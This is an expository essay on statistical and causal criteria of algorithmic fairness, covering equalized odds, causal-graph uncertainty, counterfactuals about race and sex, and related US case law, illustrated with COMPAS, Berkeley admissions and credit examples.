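The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, offers an argument that does not depend on a disputed graph. Everyone receives a coin at random, labeled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could predict better. In this example, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

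| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labeled 0.75, 8 labeled 0.125 | 10 labeled 0.6, 10 labeled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Share of predicted heads that land heads | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm fails equalized odds and predictive parity even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50. Hedden concludes that neither criterion is necessary for a prediction to be fair. Of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, he concludes that only calibration might be necessary.

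Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden's example leaves out what is morally troubling about real predictions. We can learn a coin's bias by flipping it many times, but a court can't estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending by releasing the same person many times. It relies on data about other people, which may conflict with the defendant's right to be treated as an individual. Viganò and colleagues argue that equalized odds could still be necessary for such predictions. But Hedden also describes a version in which the algorithm predicts real behavior, such as reoffending, from any features, and people are then assigned to rooms at random. An algorithm trained on other people's records could fit that description and still not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

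The random assignment limits what the example implies about race. With thousands of people in each room, chance would give both rooms nearly the same mix of coins and nearly the same error rates. A large gap would suggest that something other than chance had sorted people into the rooms. Hedden accepts that race, unlike room membership, influences people's features and behavior, and that a violation of these criteria can be initial evidence of unfairness. He adds that the unfairness may lie in society or in how people use a prediction. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue against leaving all such concerns to decision-makers, because predictive models must meet their own standards of justice in addition to being accurate.

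### A warning or a target

The replies defend equalized odds better as a warning than as a target. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined the most accurate predictors under six causal graphs, three in which the features cause the outcome and three in which the outcome causes the features. Only one graph guarantees separation, and only if the predictor does not use group membership. In that graph, a condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Unequal error rates are therefore normal even for highly accurate models trained on representative data.

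Pfohl, Harris and colleagues nevertheless recommend that auditors keep comparing groups and add a second comparison. For this, the auditor reweights the whole population to match a group's mix of some characteristic, such as credit ratings, and then checks whether the group's results still differ. If the invented court's auditor knew each defendant's risk and reweighted by it, the difference would disappear under the single threshold and reappear under the double standard. As with matching, the auditor needs causal assumptions to choose the characteristic, and a bad model can still pass.

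Critics and defenders can agree on all of this and still disagree about which people should count as alike. Equalized odds compares people with the same eventual outcome, while parity by signal and the single threshold compare people with the same risk at the time of the decision. A judge knows at most the risk, which is a good reason to base decisions on it. But under the invented court's first policy, 37% of the people in group 1 who would not have reoffended go to jail, compared with 6% in group 0. Someone who thinks that people who would not reoffend should face the same chance of jail in both groups can object to this policy without making any mistake about the causal graph.

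Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the debate about making algorithms fair is misdirected, because an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. On that view, choosing between equal error rates and equal thresholds matters less than examining the court or bank that uses the algorithm.

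## Whether the causal model can be known well enough

Baer and colleagues drew a graph in which a loan applicant's features come before repayment, and Makar and D'Amour drew one in which pneumonia comes before the X-ray. Equalized odds looks misguided in the first and sensible in the second, but recorded data rarely show which kind of graph is right. *Causal Fairness Analysis* cites a theorem that observational data alone almost never determine counterfactual probabilities, so an analyst has to add assumptions. The analyst can check some of them against the data and others with an experiment, but there is at least one that no experiment can test.

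### Arrows and hidden common causes

Each causal graph implies certain independences, so data can rule some graphs out. But different graphs often imply the same independences. If V1 and V3 are independent among people with the same V2, the graph could be V1 → V2 → V3, V1 ← V2 ← V3 or V1 ← V2 → V3. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) uses an example like this to explain why an algorithm that searches for causal graphs usually finds a set of them. Such algorithms also produce different results from the same data. When Zanna and colleagues ran three of them on the Adult income data, paths relevant to fairness were present, absent or unresolved, depending on the algorithm.

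The order of events settles the direction of many arrows, since a new arrest cannot cause earlier convictions. Assumptions about equations can also have testable consequences. Kusner and colleagues point out that if a feature equals a multiple of A plus an independent background factor, subtracting A's contribution recovers that factor, and any prediction based on the factor alone must satisfy demographic parity. If what remains after the subtraction is more spread out in one group than in the other, the equation is wrong.

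Unrecorded common causes are harder to rule out. The COMPAS graph allows for an unrecorded common cause of race and age, but not of prior convictions and reoffending, although unstable housing, for example, might contribute to both. A reviewer of Zhang and Bareinboim's paper objected that such causes could link any pair of variables other than the prediction, and asked whether it was reasonable to assume there were none in the COMPAS data. An experiment avoids this problem for any variable it assigns at random. A researcher could randomly vary the convictions listed in a fictional case file and see how judges respond, but no one can randomly assign real criminal records.

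### Cross-world independence

The indirect part of an error-rate gap requires a stronger assumption. It combines a person's actual group with the convictions that person would have had in the other group, and no one belongs to both. The assumption that makes such combinations calculable is called cross-world independence. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states it as

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′)

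Here M(a′) is the value the mediator would take if A were a′, and Y(a, m) is the outcome if A were a and the mediator were m. The symbol ⊥ means that the two are independent, even though A cannot be both a and a′ at once.

Experiments cannot test cross-world independence, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all people would finish college if they grew up poor. Suppose also that, if everyone grew up wealthy, 50% would repay a loan if we made them all finish college, and 50% would repay if we prevented them all from finishing. Cross-world independence then implies that 50% would repay if they grew up wealthy but had the education they would have had in poverty. But that share is 100% if each person repays only with the education they would have had in poverty, and 0% if each repays only with the opposite education. Every experiment would give the same results in all three cases, because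 no one can grow up both wealthy and poor.

Zhang and Bareinboim had suggested that a randomized experiment could reveal their direct and indirect effects. The reviewer replied that this is true only of "controlled" direct effects, which fix the mediator at the same value for everyone. A court could compare predictions for Black and white defendants after entering two prior convictions for each. In the paper's effects, each person's mediator instead takes the value it would have had in a particular group. To calculate these effects, Zhang and Bareinboim assume that the background factors in their model are independent. The reviewer called this assumption "not empirically testable via randomized experiments", because it implies cross-world independence. Pearl (2001) had already shown in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that experiments determine the average direct effect of this kind only with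 an added independence condition.

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) observes that researchers usually equate the assumption with the absence of any common cause of the mediator and the outcome that is itself affected by A. Neighborhood could be such a cause if race affects where people live, and where they live affects both their convictions and their chance of rearrest. Controlled effects do not require the assumption, but they provide no indirect part that could be added to the direct part to equal the gap.

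The objection matters more for a classifier's indirect part than for its direct part. An auditor can measure the direct part by running the classifier, but the indirect part links a defendant's convictions in one world to the outcome in another.

### The standard fairness model

An analyst who cannot specify every arrow may still know roughly what role each variable plays. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim propose the standard fairness model, which sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute, the confounders that it does not affect, the mediators that it may affect, and the outcome. Arrows connect the groups, but the model does not specify how the variables within a group affect one another.

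For COMPAS, age and gender are the confounders, and juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the charge are the mediators. Counting the option of no arrows, there are 25 ways to draw arrows among the three mediators without creating a loop, and three ways to do so between the two confounders. The standard fairness model therefore replaces at least 75 detailed graphs with one, and people who disagree about whether juvenile offenses affect the current charge can still use the same analysis.

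An arrow in the model means only that one variable *may* affect another, so the assumptions are in the missing arrows. The basic model allows a hidden common cause between the protected attribute and the confounders, but not between any other groups of variables. The analyst must also put each variable in the right group. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, but if race affects where people can live, zip code is a mediator. Moving a variable from one group to another changes the result. In the earlier hospital example, age accounted for a spurious part of 0.04. If that variable were neighborhood, and group membership affected it, the 0.04 would count as indirect, raising the indirect part from 0.16 to 0.20.

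Grouping also helps less with error rates than with differences in predictions. Zhang and Bareinboim already group the variables in their COMPAS graph this way, but they still could not separate the indirect and spurious parts of the error-rate gap.

### When the data are a selected sample

In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue that the usual kind of causal model may be wrong however the analyst draws its arrows. Most research on counterfactual fairness assumes that the background factors are independent and that the protected attribute A shares no cause with the other variables. Together, these assumptions imply ignorability, meaning that the features people would have under a given value of A are independent of their actual A. Ignorability normally holds only in a randomized trial.

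The main example in Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic is law school admissions, which Kusner and colleagues had used to illustrate counterfactual fairness. Under ignorability, if the men who applied had been born female, they would on average have had the same grades and test scores as the women who applied. But some of those men might never have applied if they had been women. Fawkes and colleagues also imagine an applicant whose disability halves their study time. Someone who earns good grades despite this is probably exceptional and would have done even better without the disability. The usual model instead compares this person with an average applicant who has no disability.

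They accept that ignorability is roughly true of birth sex in the whole population, because sex at birth is close to random. They do not assume this of race, which is associated at birth with family education and neighborhood. Even for sex, ignorability can fail when people enter the data for reasons related to both sex and their other features. Inclusion is then a collider, and conditioning on it makes sex and the counterfactual features dependent unless the effects happen to cancel. The usual model can therefore be right only if the data cover everyone, inclusion does not depend on these variables in a way that opens a path between sex and the counterfactual features, or the effects cancel, violating faithfulness.

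Sometimes the data show that no causal model of the usual kind can give the right counterfactuals. The Adult data include everyone in a census sample who meets certain rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. Women are about 0.475 times as likely as men to be included. The usual model requires that a woman's chance of inclusion, had she been a man, equal her actual chance divided by 0.475. But a woman who meets the rules is certain to be included, so her chance as a man would have to be about 210%, which is impossible. A model that passes this test could still be wrong.

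An analyst who fits the usual model anyway gets a weaker guarantee. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic prove that any predictor that is counterfactually fair according to such a model satisfies demographic parity in the selected data. They argue that if the model's counterfactuals are wrong, demographic parity in that data is all that is guaranteed. Rosenblatt and Witter made a different claim, which Silva disputed, that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically the same. A predictor that is counterfactually fair under the true model may violate demographic parity in a selected sample, as the invented lab-test classifier did.

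The difference can be harmful when equalized odds is the right criterion. Any model of the usual kind fitted to the patients tested would wrongly imply that the lab-test classifier was unfair, even though its error rates were equal. If the hospital responded by randomly removing flags from poor patients until both groups were flagged at the same rate, the share of sick poor patients it missed would rise from 20% to 49%.

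### Ranges instead of single figures

Researchers have responded to these problems by calculating ranges, comparing many graphs, testing causal hypotheses and studying what happens when models conflict. Most of this work concerns criteria other than equal error rates.

Partial identification means calculating the range of values that the data and assumptions allow. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* does this for COMPAS scores by sampling causal models. Unrecorded background factors could take any number of values, but Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim prove that a limited number is enough to reproduce both the data and the quantity of interest, so the possible models can be searched. With four yes-or-no variables, each factor needs at most 17 values. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the 95% intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious parts all contained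 the true values.

The COMPAS intervals are often wide. Being over 30 directly changes a defendant's chance of a score above 5 by between −24 and 0.1 percentage points. The indirect effect of being male on that chance is between −6 and 17 points. Collecting more records of the same kind would not remove the uncertainty that comes from several models fitting the data. The intervals also assume that the causal graph is correct. Rho and colleagues note that they cannot compare these results directly with false positive or false negative rates, because their measures ignore whether the defendant reoffended.

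Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, calculate ranges for criteria based on error rates. They use only A, Y and the prediction, and consider three problems: a recorded outcome that differs from the one of interest, a selected sample, and other policies that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate a bank charges. For each problem, the analyst draws a graph, sets a limit on how severe the problem could be, and computes the smallest and largest values the fairness measure could have. All 14 of the standard data sets they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. Demographic parity was the most robust criterion and predictive parity the most fragile. In general, criteria that depended more on the outcome were more fragile.

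ProPublica's table allows a simple calculation of this kind. Suppose up to 5% of the defendants with no new arrest in each group did reoffend but were never caught. If all of the uncaught black defendants had scored above 4 and all of the uncaught white defendants had scored 4 or below, the 21-point gap in false positive rates would shrink to 17 points. In the opposite case it would grow to 28. For the gap to disappear, at least 21% of those with no new arrest in each group would have to be uncaught reoffenders, with scores distributed as in the first case. A critic who blames the gap on undetected crime would need evidence of an error that large. But the calculation does not show which causal path produced the gap.

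### Many graphs at once

Valério and colleagues measure how much a counterfactual fairness audit depends on the choice of causal graph. They draw repeated random samples from the data, run a search algorithm on each, and collect every graph that fits. For each graph, they calculate how many predictions would change if people's protected attribute were different. The analyst can forbid particular arrows but does not have to supply a graph.

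In a simulation, the analysts first assumed only that A comes before the other features. On average, 60% of one classifier's negative predictions became positive when A changed from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 50% to 71%. When they instead assumed only that there was no arrow from A to one particular feature, the estimate fell to 0.3%, with an interval of 0% to 5%. The two intervals suggest fairly clear but opposite answers about whether changing A often changes these predictions.

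They also trained classifiers on the COMPAS data without race as an input. They assumed that race, age and sex come before the other features and do not affect one another, which left 352 graphs. Of the white defendants who one classifier predicted would not reoffend, 29% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Black. Both ends of the interval round to 29%. For two other types of classifier, the figures were 27% and 42%.

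Rho and colleagues, using the same data source, concluded that COMPAS scores are counterfactually fair with respect to race. The two analyses examine different predictors and also treat the link between race and criminal history differently. Rho and colleagues' graph allows unrecorded common causes and has no causal path from race to the score. Valério and colleagues assume that there are no hidden variables, so if race is also unconnected to age and sex, any association between race and prior convictions must be an effect of race. The narrow interval around 29% therefore does not reflect the main source of doubt, which is whether the causal graph is right.

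Valério and colleagues count changed predictions regardless of the true outcome, so these results do not concern error rates. But the same disagreement affects how we interpret an error-rate gap. The part of the gap that comes through prior convictions is indirect if race affects convictions, and spurious if race and convictions only share a cause.

### Testing a causal hypothesis

Bhadane and colleagues applied the weaker of their two tests, which allows for a hidden factor behind both department choice and admission, to Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million sets of proportions consistent with the data, and in every set the relevant pairs added up to less than 0.4, below the test's threshold of 1. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions process is "undecidable" from these data.

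They also calculate a range for the controlled direct effect of sex in each department, which is the difference between men's and women's admission rates if every applicant had applied there. The width of the range in percentage points is 200 minus the percentage of men and the percentage of women who applied to that department. If 30% of men and 10% of women applied, the range is 160 points wide out of a possible 200. It is this wide because the data contain almost no information about how the department would have treated people who applied elsewhere.

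A second data set covers 5,239 PhD students at a large Dutch university, where 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women graduated with distinction. The difference remained within academic fields. The data count as evidence of unfairness if no hidden factor affects both field and distinction, but the verdict is again "undecidable" if one might. The weaker test was unlikely to give any other result, because distinctions are so rare that the proportions could add up to more than 1 only if over 93% of the men or of the women were in a single field.

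Neither data set records a true outcome, such as how well a rejected applicant would have done, so neither can be used to test equalized odds. But analogous reasoning applies. If a graph implies that a fair classifier has equal error rates, unequal rates mean that either the classifier is unfair or the graph is wrong. The auditor can't tell which without other evidence for the graph.

### Two models of the same applicants

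*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) reports error rates. It uses computer models, not human participants, to represent two credit officers with different beliefs about how gender affects credit risk. Both models learn from the German Credit data and then evaluate the same 300 applicants. Their causal graphs are identical except that only one includes a direct arrow from gender to credit risk. Each model approves applicants with at least a 70% predicted chance of being a good risk.

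| | With the direct arrow | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 44% |
| Men approved | 83% | 61% |
| Gap in true positive rates, women minus men | −57 points | −13 points |
| Chance of ranking a good risk above a bad one | 56% | 56% |

The models disagree about 65 of the 300 applicants, or 22%, although they are almost equally accurate. The data also barely determine whether the arrow belongs in the graph. Its estimated weight is 0.383, and two standard errors below that is 0.003, which is almost the same as having no arrow. For someone with about a 70% chance of being a good risk, the arrow changes that chance by only about 8 percentage points. It still changes many approvals because many predictions are close to the threshold.

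Álvarez concludes that bias is "situated", meaning that it depends on the causal model of the person judging it. The results show only that each model made its own decisions, with different error rates. If both officers audited the *same* decisions, they would calculate the same error-rate gap whatever they believed about gender, though they could still disagree about what caused it.

### Evidence that could settle a dispute

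Better data could help answer whether race affects the number of prior convictions. Suppose one expert thinks that heavier policing adds convictions to Black defendants' records, and another thinks that the whole difference between Black and white defendants' records reflects conduct. Surveys that ask people about their own offending would measure conduct independently of the police. If Black respondents have more convictions than white respondents who report the same conduct, the first expert's explanation becomes more plausible, provided that both groups answer equally honestly. Similarly, if a city suddenly ended extra patrols in some neighborhoods and convictions there fell while crimes reported by victims did not, policing probably accounted for some of the earlier convictions.

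When the dispute is about a particular hidden factor, investigators can try to record it. Berkeley could have compared men and women from the same state who applied to the same department, which would have addressed Kruskal's example. Other factors might remain, but a critic would have to name one and explain why it is strong enough to change the result.

Zanna and colleagues distinguish uncertainties that better data or expert knowledge can reduce from disagreements about values. A survey cannot settle whether it is acceptable for a court to rely on convictions that reflect both conduct and policing. They also argue that "indeterminate" should be an acceptable result of an audit, and that an institution's response should be proportionate to the evidence. The difference in PhD distinctions, for example, would justify asking the university to review how its committees make awards, even though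 it does not prove that they discriminated.

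## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

Better data might show whether policing adds convictions to Black defendants' records, but it would not tell us what it means for one of those defendants to have been white. Anthis and Veitch, whose theorem links equal error rates to counterfactual fairness, give the example of Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant rated as high-risk based on where he has lived, his work history, and his arrests and convictions. If Bob were white, his parents might also be white, or the change might begin with his grandparents. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighborhood or in a majority-white one. His schooling and income might be the same or different. Anthis and Veitch find no established answers to these questions and do not try to supply them.

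Whether a tool is counterfactually fair can depend on this choice. Suppose a tool flags anyone with three convictions, and Bob has three, one of which resulted from heavy patrols in his neighborhood. If the police stop everyone there equally often, a white Bob from the same neighborhood also has three convictions, so the tool still flags him. A white Bob from a lightly policed neighborhood has only two, so he is not flagged. The earlier equation for convictions, W = U_W + A, gave a single answer only because, under that equation, changing a Black defendant's race always removes one conviction.

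### Features that partly make up a category

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that the problem is more basic than which counterfactual to choose. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. In the Berkeley graph, sex affects admission both directly and through department choice. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst might imagine that everyone applies to the math department and compare admissions when every form says "male" with admissions when every form says "female".

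This calculation assumes that sex would influence the committee in the same way if men and women were equally likely to apply in math. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt this. In their view, part of what it means socially to be a woman is that people steer women toward some fields and associate others with men. If that pattern disappeared, the category would change, and committees might respond to it differently.

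They compare sex to being Catholic. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are constitutive of Catholicism, meaning that they are part of what makes the religion what it is. They are not effects of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. A causal graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" would let an analyst suppose that every Catholic attended Saturday services at a synagogue instead and that Catholicism was otherwise unchanged.

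Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's other argument is about why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and unkind, but attached earlobes have no wider social meaning. If people with attached earlobes were rare in math departments because teachers had discouraged them, the same rejection would be wrong in a further way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that there is little justification for separating the direct effect of sex from its indirect effects, because the supposed indirect effects are what make the direct effect discriminatory.

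The earlobe example explains why we care more about some categories than others, but we can still ask whether a committee would have admitted a particular applicant if her form had said "male". Changing one form doesn't change the social meaning of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can imagine such changes for individuals, but deny that these changes isolate the effect of a social category.

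Their objection is therefore more serious for the indirect path in the COMPAS graph, which runs from race through prior convictions. If exposure to heavier policing is part of what it means to be Black in the United States, an analyst cannot vary race and policing separately. People could agree that policing inflates the records and still disagree about whether to call the cause "race".

### Discrimination as a moral concept

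Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, applies a similar argument to detecting discrimination. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white makeup to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. Audit studies use the same idea. Researchers might send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name and attribute any difference in the responses to race alone.

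Kohler-Hausmann thinks this interpretation reduces race to signs such as skin color. On the constructivist view, which is widely accepted among academics, those signs matter only because of practices such as slavery, segregation and immigration control. Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination, but these studies do so because we already believe employers should treat people with the same credentials alike, whatever their race.

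Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", a phrase taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Calling an action discriminatory, like calling it cowardly, both describes and judges it. A researcher deciding which credentials should be identical in an audit study must therefore have a view about what employers owe applicants. Many users of causal graphs could accept this point. Kilbertus and colleagues already leave people to decide which variables are resolving, meaning that race may acceptably affect a decision through them.

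Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, imagine that a lender rejects Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000 a year. One explanation is that she would have received the loan if she had earned $60,000, and another is that she would have received it if she had not been Latina. On one standard philosophical account, we test such claims by considering the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the "if" part is true. They point out that similarity is vague, and that different ways of ranking the worlds can give contradictory answers.

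Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, holds only the background factors fixed and lets race affect the person's other features. Kasirzadeh and Smart misdescribe it as assuming that everything about a person except race or sex stays the same. The difficulty remains under the correct definition, because someone still has to decide which of Nora's features would change. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend making such choices and value judgments explicit.

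### Marcellesi's defense of race as a cause

An older objection comes from statisticians, including Paul Holland and Donald Rubin. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs it as follows. Race is a necessary property, so a person of one race could not have been of another. There is therefore no fact about what would have happened to that person as a member of another race, so the effect of race on that person is undefined. Since every cause must have a defined effect, race is not a cause.

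Marcellesi rejects the first and last steps. Holland's standard also implies that a child's primary school results cannot affect which secondary school the child attends, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that some causes do not fit the statisticians' definition.

Holland counts a variable as a cause only if it could be a treatment in an experiment, even an impractical or unethical one. Marcellesi describes such an experiment for race. Thirty days after conception, researchers randomly assign genes to embryos and move the embryos between mothers, so that both biology and upbringing vary. The experiment would be immoral and is beyond current technology, but it seems to break no law of nature. Marcellesi concedes that the experiment would not change a person's race if race depends on ancestry.

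Marcellesi also argues that we must treat race as a cause to explain discrimination. An employer might pay members of group A 30% less than equally qualified members of group B because he believes group A's work is worth less. The obvious explanation of a group A worker's low wage is then that she belongs to group A and the employer holds this belief.

These arguments answer Holland better than they answer Kohler-Hausmann, who says the practical difficulty of changing someone's race is irrelevant. The embryo experiment also requires choosing one of Bob's many possible lives. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that this is the wrong experiment for most discrimination claims. When a company has turned down a candidate, we want to know how it would have treated that same candidate if they had appeared to be of another race. Someone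 who had lived their whole life as a member of another race might never have applied.

*Causal agnosticism about race* proposes withholding judgment on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causation often fail for race. An auditor could accept that advice and still ask the narrower question of what a decision-maker responds to.

### Changing what the decision-maker sees

The most common narrower question is about the perception of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, explain it with a prosecutor who decides whether to charge someone. The quantity of interest is

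E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

Here D is the race the prosecutor perceives, Black (b) or white (w). X is everything else about the case, and Y is 1 if the prosecutor files charges. Only the prosecutor's perception changes, so nobody has to imagine a different life for the person arrested.

Marcellesi has three objections to replacing race with perceived race. If we do this for race, it is unclear why we should not also replace education with perceived education. When many employers contribute to a wage gap, it is unclear whose perceptions count. And if race does not cause the perception, something else must, such as skin color, and then the employer is discriminating by skin color rather than race.

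Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) object that D and X are hard to separate. They cite studies in which names common among Black Americans led people to form beliefs about income and criminal records. If the researcher gives the prosecutor each person's income and record, the comparison leaves out any effect of those beliefs. This omission is a mistake if the researcher wants to measure the full effect of perceiving someone as Black on the decision. It may be reasonable when measuring discrimination, but then the researcher has made a moral judgment about which effects count.

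Weinberger argues instead that such experiments change a signal of race rather than race itself. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan put stereotypically Black or white names on résumés and counted how often employers called back. The names mattered only because employers took them as signals of race. The experimenters changed the signal to what it would plausibly have been if the applicant were of another race, and left everything else the same. Similarly, we could learn whether authenticity affects a painting's price by listing a genuine painting as a forgery, without changing whether it is genuine. The value of authenticity is a social construct, but authenticity is still different from the signals people use to detect it.

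This answers part of Kohler-Hausmann's argument, because a researcher can test for the effect of a socially constructed category without reducing it to skin color. Weinberger agrees with her that such a test cannot show why some categories deserve legal protection.

The test is simpler for a classifier that takes race as an input than for a prosecutor. An auditor can measure the direct part of an error-rate gap by changing the entry for race and running the classifier again. If the classifier uses names or addresses instead, the auditor must first decide which of them are signals of race. Weinberger says this depends partly on sociological and moral questions.

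The same method does not capture the indirect part of the effect. As Weinberger notes, an employer's current perception of a candidate's race cannot explain why the candidate lacks qualifications that others denied them years ago. Likewise, a court's risk score cannot explain a defendant's existing convictions, because the convictions came first.

### Causal relevance fairness

Another response is to keep the counterfactual but require less of it. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) defines a criterion called causal relevance fairness, which Beigang also develops in his thesis. A prediction satisfies it if, in every context X = x,

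α_{Ŷ|a} ≤ α_{Y|a}

The left side is the protected attribute's influence on the prediction, and the right side is its influence on the true outcome. If the attribute has no influence on the outcome, the criterion requires that it have none on the prediction either, which is counterfactual fairness.

Suppose being male raises a driver's chance of an accident from 10% to 14%, and we measure influence as a difference in probability. Under the new criterion, an insurer could then predict a risk up to 4 percentage points higher for a man than for the same driver as a woman. Counterfactual fairness would forbid any difference. The insurer could also ignore sex and satisfy both criteria, because the new one sets only an upper limit.

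Beigang argues that causal relevance fairness is closer to philosophical theories of discrimination than counterfactual fairness is. It also fits better with equalized odds. His thesis proves that, under certain conditions, a counterfactually fair algorithm must violate equalized odds. A perfect predictor satisfies both equalized odds and causal relevance fairness, because the protected attribute has the same influence on the prediction as on the outcome.

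But the criterion is still open to the objections to counterfactuals about race or sex, because it requires us to know how both the outcome and the prediction would change if a person's group were different. It also allows the prediction to reflect any influence the attribute has on the recorded outcome. If biased policing raises Black defendants' chance of rearrest by 10 points, a tool that predicts a 10-point higher risk because of race would pass.

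### Which results depend on the racial counterfactual

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues) divides causal definitions of fairness into two families. The first limits the effect of race or sex on decisions, and the second concerns disparities measured against what would happen under different decisions. Only the first requires an account of what it would mean for a person to have been of another race.

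| Measure or result | What changes hypothetically | Requires a person's race to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Nothing | No |
| Direct part of the gap | The race entered in the classifier | No, if the auditor can run it |
| Indirect part of the gap | Convictions, to what they would be in another group | Yes |
| Spurious part of the gap | The group of the people compared, and everything it affects | Yes |
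| Equivalence with counterfactual fairness | A person's group, and everything it affects | Yes |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | The decision, such as detention | No |

The objections are therefore most serious for the full decomposition and for Anthis and Veitch's theorem. If "Bob as a white man" has no clear meaning, neither does the claim that equal error rates show he would have received the same score. Makar and D'Amour's result about changing hospital populations is unaffected because it compares groups of real patients. Counterfactual equalized odds is also unaffected, since a court can release or detain a defendant without changing who the defendant is.

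In *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, a July 2026 commentary on testing and machine learning, Suk favors causal methods, arguing that equalized odds can detect a disparity but cannot explain it, even with unlimited data. In Suk's example, an exam question is unfair if group membership affects the answer directly, but not if the groups answer differently because they differ in ability. A causal graph shows these as two separate paths.

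Suk illustrates the counterfactual with a student from a high-income background who might instead have had a low-income one. This change is easier to define precisely than a change of race, because we can specify how much money the family has and when. Suk treats race in the same way, but the example makes a stronger case for causal explanations of gaps between rich and poor students than it does for causal explanations of racial gaps.

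### The counterfactuals in US case law

Advocates of causal criteria often say that courts already think in counterfactuals. Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, cites *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, where a federal appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". That comparison resembles the direct part of a gap. Counterfactual fairness differs because it allows a person's schooling and convictions to change along with race.

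Anthis and Veitch cite *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. Under the Court's test, judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex made the difference.

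Justice Alito's dissent added a woman attracted to women to the comparison. An employer who objects to gay employees would fire her too, so on that comparison sexual orientation makes the difference and sex does not. Weinberger uses the same pair of counterfactuals to show that facts about the employee don't determine which one to choose. The majority's test holds the rest of the employee's life fixed, so it supports measuring direct effects more than it supports counterfactual fairness.

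The test is incomplete even as an account of direct effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) point out that Title VII also prohibits practices in which sex was a "motivating factor", even if other factors contributed. An employer can violate that rule even if it would have made the same decision without the bias.

The other case Anthis and Veitch cite, *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), is weaker support. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for 39 nonracial variables, it found that defendants charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black victims. The Court assumed the study was valid but still ruled against him, because he had not proved that the decision-makers in his case acted with a discriminatory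 purpose.

Anthis and Veitch emphasize the word "because" in the judgment. The Court used it in saying that McCleskey would have to show that Georgia's lawmakers kept the death penalty because they expected it to have a discriminatory effect. Changing a defendant's race in a causal model would not show what the lawmakers intended. The study's main finding also concerned the victim's race. In the unadjusted figures, 7% of white defendants received death sentences, compared with 4% of Black defendants.

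### A policy as the cause

Zhang and Bareinboim rely on *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) to argue that unequal error rates need a causal explanation before they can establish liability. The case concerned disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral policy harms one group more than another. A nonprofit claimed that Texas had given too many tax credits for low-income housing to developments in mostly Black areas of Dallas and too few to those in white suburbs. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims but required "robust causality". A claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the plaintiff can identify a policy of the defendant that caused the disparity.

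Zhang and Bareinboim are right that a disparity alone is not enough, but the Court required a causal link from the defendant's policy to the disparity. *Causal Fairness Analysis* likewise describes disparate impact as the adverse effect of a neutral practice on a protected group. The decomposition instead measures paths from race to the prediction.

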